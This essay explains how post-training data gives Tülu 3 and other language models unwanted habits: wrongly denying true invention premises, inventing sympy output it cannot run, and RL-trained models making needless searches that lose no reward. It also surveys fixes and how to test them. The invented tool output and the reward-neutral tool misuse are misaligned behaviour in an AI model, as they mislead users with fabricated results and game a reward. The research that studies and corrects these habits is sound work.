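One of Tülu 3's datasets, coconot, contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against the user. About 250 of them ask about false inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the response says that he did not. After training on these prompts, Tülu 3 was asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and it wrongly denied that he had.

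The correct response to all 250 questions was to deny the premise. A model can therefore fit these examples just as well by denying every premise phrased this way as by checking who invented what, which is harder.

This case is the closest to a syntactic shortcut of all those that Murray and colleagues traced. The Watt and Franklin questions have the same part-of-speech tags, except that "lightning rod" is two nouns and "airplane" is one. They also share the words "When did" and "invent the", so the trigger could be the grammar, the verb "invent", or both together. Two more questions would help distinguish these possibilities. "When did Neil Armstrong reach the moon?" has exactly the same tags as the Watt question but a different verb. "In what year was the lightning rod invented by Benjamin Franklin?" keeps the verb but changes the grammar. If Tülu 3 denied that Armstrong reached the moon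 but accepted that Franklin invented the lightning rod, the grammar would be the more likely trigger.

TURF can find only a correlation between a feature of the prompts and a behaviour. To test for a cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models, varying how many training examples rejected false inventions and how many accepted true ones. They measured how often each model denied a true invention. Either removing examples that rejected false inventions or adding examples that accepted true ones reduced this error. All the models still rejected over 90% of false inventions.

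They also trained models without the rest of coconot, varying only the number of invention examples. These models denied true inventions less often, so the other coconot prompts must have made Tülu 3 more likely to contradict users in general. The phrasing of the question is therefore only part of the cause, and removing just the 250 examples might leave some of the error in place.

A second retraining experiment shows how closely a model's habit can follow its training data. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the more than 100,000 training examples with that layout. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the training data, the model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model used it more often as the share of examples containing it increased. Repairing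 only some of the examples may therefore weaken a habit without removing it.

### Cues that are not grammatical

The other main cases involve words and formatting. Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt contains formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. TURF's count for formal vocabulary was 831 out of 1,000. The cue here is word choice rather than syntax, since "explain" would fit the same template as "elucidate".

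In the second case, the cue is LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. It appears in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, compared with 0.07% in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it uses sympy it may invent the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their content, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

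The third case comes from data-extraction tasks, whose prompts have headings such as "Context:" and ask for short answers. Rewriting 1,500 logic questions in this style made Tülu 3's answers 70% shorter on average and lowered its performance by 14%. The change hardly affected Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, so the new layout probably didn't simply make the questions harder. A test for syntactic shortcuts could use the same control by comparing a model trained on data containing the template with one that wasn't.

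### Does reinforcement learning remove these habits?

TURF traces the finished model's behaviour to the supervised fine-tuning data, in which each prompt comes with a response to imitate. After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 went through two more training stages, one using pairs of better and worse answers and the other using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Murray and colleagues measured three habits, including giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, in the versions Ai2 released after each stage. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but eliminated none of them. The habits also appeared in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, most consistently in the smallest.

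Habits may survive partly because reinforcement learning needs examples of the better behaviour to reward. It typically samples several answers to a prompt and strengthens those that score higher than the rest. Suppose a model accepts the Franklin premise in only one of every 1,000 answers. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers would then include an acceptance, and the other groups would contain no better answer to strengthen. If the model accepted the premise 30% of the time, more than 99% of groups would include an acceptance. In controlled experiments on generating sequences, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that training with a sparse reward could not bring out behaviour that the starting model hardly ever produced, but a reward that gave accurate credit for partial progress could.

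A habit may also survive because it doesn't lower the model's reward. That explains the short answers in Malay better than the invented sympy output, which persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics even though it lowered accuracy there. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026; SFT is supervised fine-tuning) makes a more hopeful claim in its title, but it concerns damaged reasoning steps in the training data, not a link between a type of prompt and a type of response.

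Reinforcement learning can also create shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model web search and Python, and trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They added a cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag that looks like a reference to a web index. When they later put the same tag on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard test set, the model made unnecessary searches on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model lost no reward if it searched, ignored the result and answered correctly.

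Yang and colleagues then had another model judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. With this penalty, searches fell to 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on the tagged problems was 93% instead of 83%. A similar reward might work for syntactic shortcuts if a judge checked whether the model had answered the question actually asked, but the judge would have to be free of the shortcut too.

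The model didn't always learn to follow the cue. The researchers attached tags suggesting Python to the mathematics problems, but these tags caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The model had improved a lot on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it learns a cue only for a tool it has learned to use well. If they are right, a model could pass a test for shortcuts early in training and fail it later, once it has become better at the task.

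### Removing or balancing examples

Removing the responsible examples is the simplest repair. The 250 invention questions make up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's data, so deleting them barely shrinks the dataset. Removal also avoids writing new examples, which could introduce new patterns. The main risk is losing what the examples were supposed to teach, but the models still rejected false inventions without the invention questions. Removal is less attractive when the examples are numerous, as with the 100,000 mathematics solutions, although in that case deleting one phrase from each solution was enough.

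Adding balancing examples keeps the original lesson and teaches the model where it stops applying. If the data has 250 questions that call for denial and a developer adds 250 about true inventions in the same wording, the wording alone predicts denial only half the time, so the model has to use the names to do better. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) automates this for word cues in natural language inference. The method finds word pairs that predict a label too well. A language model then rewrites the premises of some of the affected examples so that the correct label changes but the word pair stays, until the pair appears with conflicting labels about equally often. A sampling scheme during training is meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

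Examples added to balance a dataset may contain a shortcut too, as the misleading passives did when researchers added them to BERT's training data. For example, if all the added questions about true inventions concerned famous Americans, a model might learn to accept only American inventors. Both kinds of example should therefore cover the same range of names, objects and periods.

Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. Developers can balance it by adding ties, which are pairs where neither answer is better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses ties by how much each would change the model's reliance on a spurious feature. Such methods help mainly with features of answers, such as length, whereas a syntactic template is a feature of the prompt.

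Most of these repairs require the developer to know the cue. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that finds and removes spurious correlations without labels for them, and reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks. The method would be worth trying on the planted link in OLMo-2, where the right answer is known.

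### Varying the grammar

Shaib and colleagues recommend making the training data more syntactically diverse within each domain. They do not test this, and a limited search in October 2026 found no test by anyone else.

Variety within a domain is not enough if each domain has its own templates, so the recommendation needs one addition. The following table shows how much information a prompt's template gives about its domain when there are two equally common domains. One bit identifies the domain with certainty.

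| Templates in the training data | Information about the domain |
|---|---|
| One template for each domain | 1 bit |
| Ten templates for each domain, none shared | 1 bit |
| Ten templates in both domains, each three times as common in one as in the other | 0.19 bits |
| Ten templates in both domains, all equally common in both | 0 bits |

Using ten templates per domain instead of one makes the link between template and domain harder to learn, because the model sees each template a tenth as often, but the link remains just as reliable. Only sharing templates between domains makes it less reliable. The first version of FLAN had the same problem with its ten wordings per dataset. They were chosen at random, so a wording didn't predict the answer within a dataset, but each wording still identified its dataset.

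A test could repeat the OLMo-2 experiment with three training sets of the same size: one template per relation, ten templates per relation with none shared, and ten templates that all the relations share. The sentences would have to name the relation, because a shared template with the neutral wording wouldn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or a capital. If variety alone helps, the loss with another relation's template should be smaller for the second set than for the first. If only sharing helps, the loss should shrink only for the third.

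Templates can't always be shared across topics. A request to summarise a news article and a question about a capital city naturally differ in grammar, and forcing them into the same templates would produce prompts that nobody writes. The priority should be templates that real users might apply to more than one topic.

### Balancing the wording against the answer

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, each built on three events. It pairs questions that share wording but have opposite answers, and puts one question of each pair in the training data and the other in the test. For example, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but umbrella sales do not cause traffic jams. One question asks whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon season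 increases both (yes).

If all the events were related like this, the first type of question would always have the answer "no" and the second always "yes", so a model could answer from the wording. Wang and colleagues therefore add an equal number of pairs in which the answers are reversed:

| | Umbrella sales, traffic jams, monsoon season | Typing practice, typing speed, city budget week |
|---|---|---|
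| Does the first cause the second? | No | Yes |
| Does the third cause the other two? | Yes | No |

They also write half the pairs of each kind as questions ("Will the increase of…") and half as statements for the model to judge ("An increase in… leads to…"). Each wording then goes with "yes" as often as with "no". This is stricter than choosing wordings at random, which can leave small imbalances.

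A small Llama model trained only on the answers scored 52% on questions like these, no better than its 53% before training. On two other causal structures, it rose only from 61% to 64% and from 63% to 66%. These scores suggest that the wording held few clues to the answers, but the pairing of questions may have hidden some. A model that copied the answer of the most similar training question would be wrong, because that question would be the partner with the opposite answer, and such errors could cancel out gains from a wording shortcut. The main experiments also weren't run without the wording control, so they can't show how much it helps.

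A developer can easily adapt the design to training data if they can write matching examples with opposite answers. The design balances wording across "yes" and "no" answers, but it would not remove a link between grammar and topic. To remove that link, each template has to occur equally often with each topic, as in the last row of the table of templates above.

### Rewording the question before the model answers

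All the repairs so far require training, which someone who uses a model through a paid service usually can't do. That person can still change the prompt. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested rewording on four sets of mathematics problems with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They collected the questions that a model got wrong and matched each one with the question it got right whose grammatical structure was most similar. They then had Llama-3 rewrite the failed question in the structure of its match without changing the meaning, and gave the new version to the original model. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent:

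| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 37.8 → 46.0 | 61.7 → 68.9 | 77.6 → 82.4 | 59.6 → 68.7 |
| Granite-7B | 24.0 → 35.7 | 44.4 → 56.3 | 50.0 → 65.5 | 64.1 → 73.8 |
| Llama-8B | 75.4 → 83.3 | 79.9 → 83.9 | 94.8 → 98.3 | 81.4 → 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 → 59.7 | 63.3 → 71.6 | 70.7 → 85.2 | 47.3 → 59.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5 → 88.9 | 92.4 → 93.9 | 97.1 → 97.6 | 91.8 → 93.6 |

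Every score rises, but none could have fallen, because only the failed questions were reworded. On GSM8K, rewording corrected 57 of Qwen's answers. Qwen had already answered about 1,115 other questions correctly, so the gain would disappear if rewording those made it fail on 5% of them. For Llama, the figure is about 10%. A user does not know in advance which questions the model will get wrong, and so would have to reword all of them or use some other sign to choose which to reword.

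Williamson and colleagues propose such a method, in which they would reword the most complex quarter of the questions and compare accuracy before and after, but they did not have time to run it. Their measure of complexity also depends on length, although it is supposed not to, because one of its three parts is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", that part is 5, while the part for the distance between related words is only 0.2. Failed GSM8K questions scored 3 to 5 points higher on this measure on average than the others, perhaps only because they were longer and involved more steps.

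The results also don't show that the familiar structure caused the improvement. The experiment didn't include random rewordings for comparison, which would also change some wrong answers to right ones. Some of the new versions are easier in other ways too. One original problem describes a birthday trip to the circus in three long sentences, and the rewritten problem keeps little more than the number of tickets and the price. One annotator checked ten pairs and found that all of them kept the meaning, but the check covered only pairs in which the rewording had worked.

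Even if rewording helps, it works around a syntactic shortcut without removing it, and it could make one worse. Borrowing the structure of a question the model handles well is harmless when both questions belong to the same task. But if a question about French food is reworded with the grammar of a geography question, a model with a shortcut might answer "France". No style of wording is known to be safe in all cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions for models that grade other models' answers, and none of the six kinds of variation consistently improved agreement. When a shortcut is suspected, it is safer to ask the question in several templates from different domains and check whether the answers disagree.

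Adding text before the question can also weaken a habit. Murray and colleagues put sample exchanges in front of invention questions with true premises. Samples in which the model accepted such premises reduced Tülu 3's denials, but so did unrelated samples. Even samples in which the model denied premises made the error less frequent than it was with no samples. The researchers suggest that Tülu 3 had learned the habit for short questions with no text before them, and that any earlier text makes a prompt less like its training data. This helps in ordinary use, where a conversation often precedes the question, but a tester who adds worked examples to a prompt may hide the fault.

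### Checking a repair

A repaired model will probably do well on the templates used to repair it, so before changing anything, the developer should set aside some of the suspect templates for testing. If the repair adds questions about real inventions in the form "When did Franklin invent…", the test might use "In what year did Franklin invent…" and "When did Armstrong reach…". If the model improves only on the first form, it has learned an exception for one type of sentence.

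The test should include false premises as well as true ones, since a model that has stopped contradicting anyone would pass a test with only true premises. It should also include tasks unrelated to the repair, to detect forgetting. To test for a link between template and domain, the developer can reuse the five prompt settings from Shaib and colleagues, with templates from the right domain and from others. The developer should assign the domains from training records, not from the model's own answers, and keep the same assignment before and after the repair.

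Any retraining changes a model's behaviour somewhat, so the repaired model needs a control. If the repair removed 250 examples, the developer should train another model on the original data with 250 random examples removed, and train each version more than once. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a small chance difference between training runs for an improvement.

Correct answers to a few prompts are weak evidence that a repair worked. If a repaired model makes no errors on 20 unrelated questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 questions without an error, each about a different fact. The developer should ask them without any preceding text and repeat the test after every later stage of training, because those stages can strengthen a shortcut that the repair only weakened.
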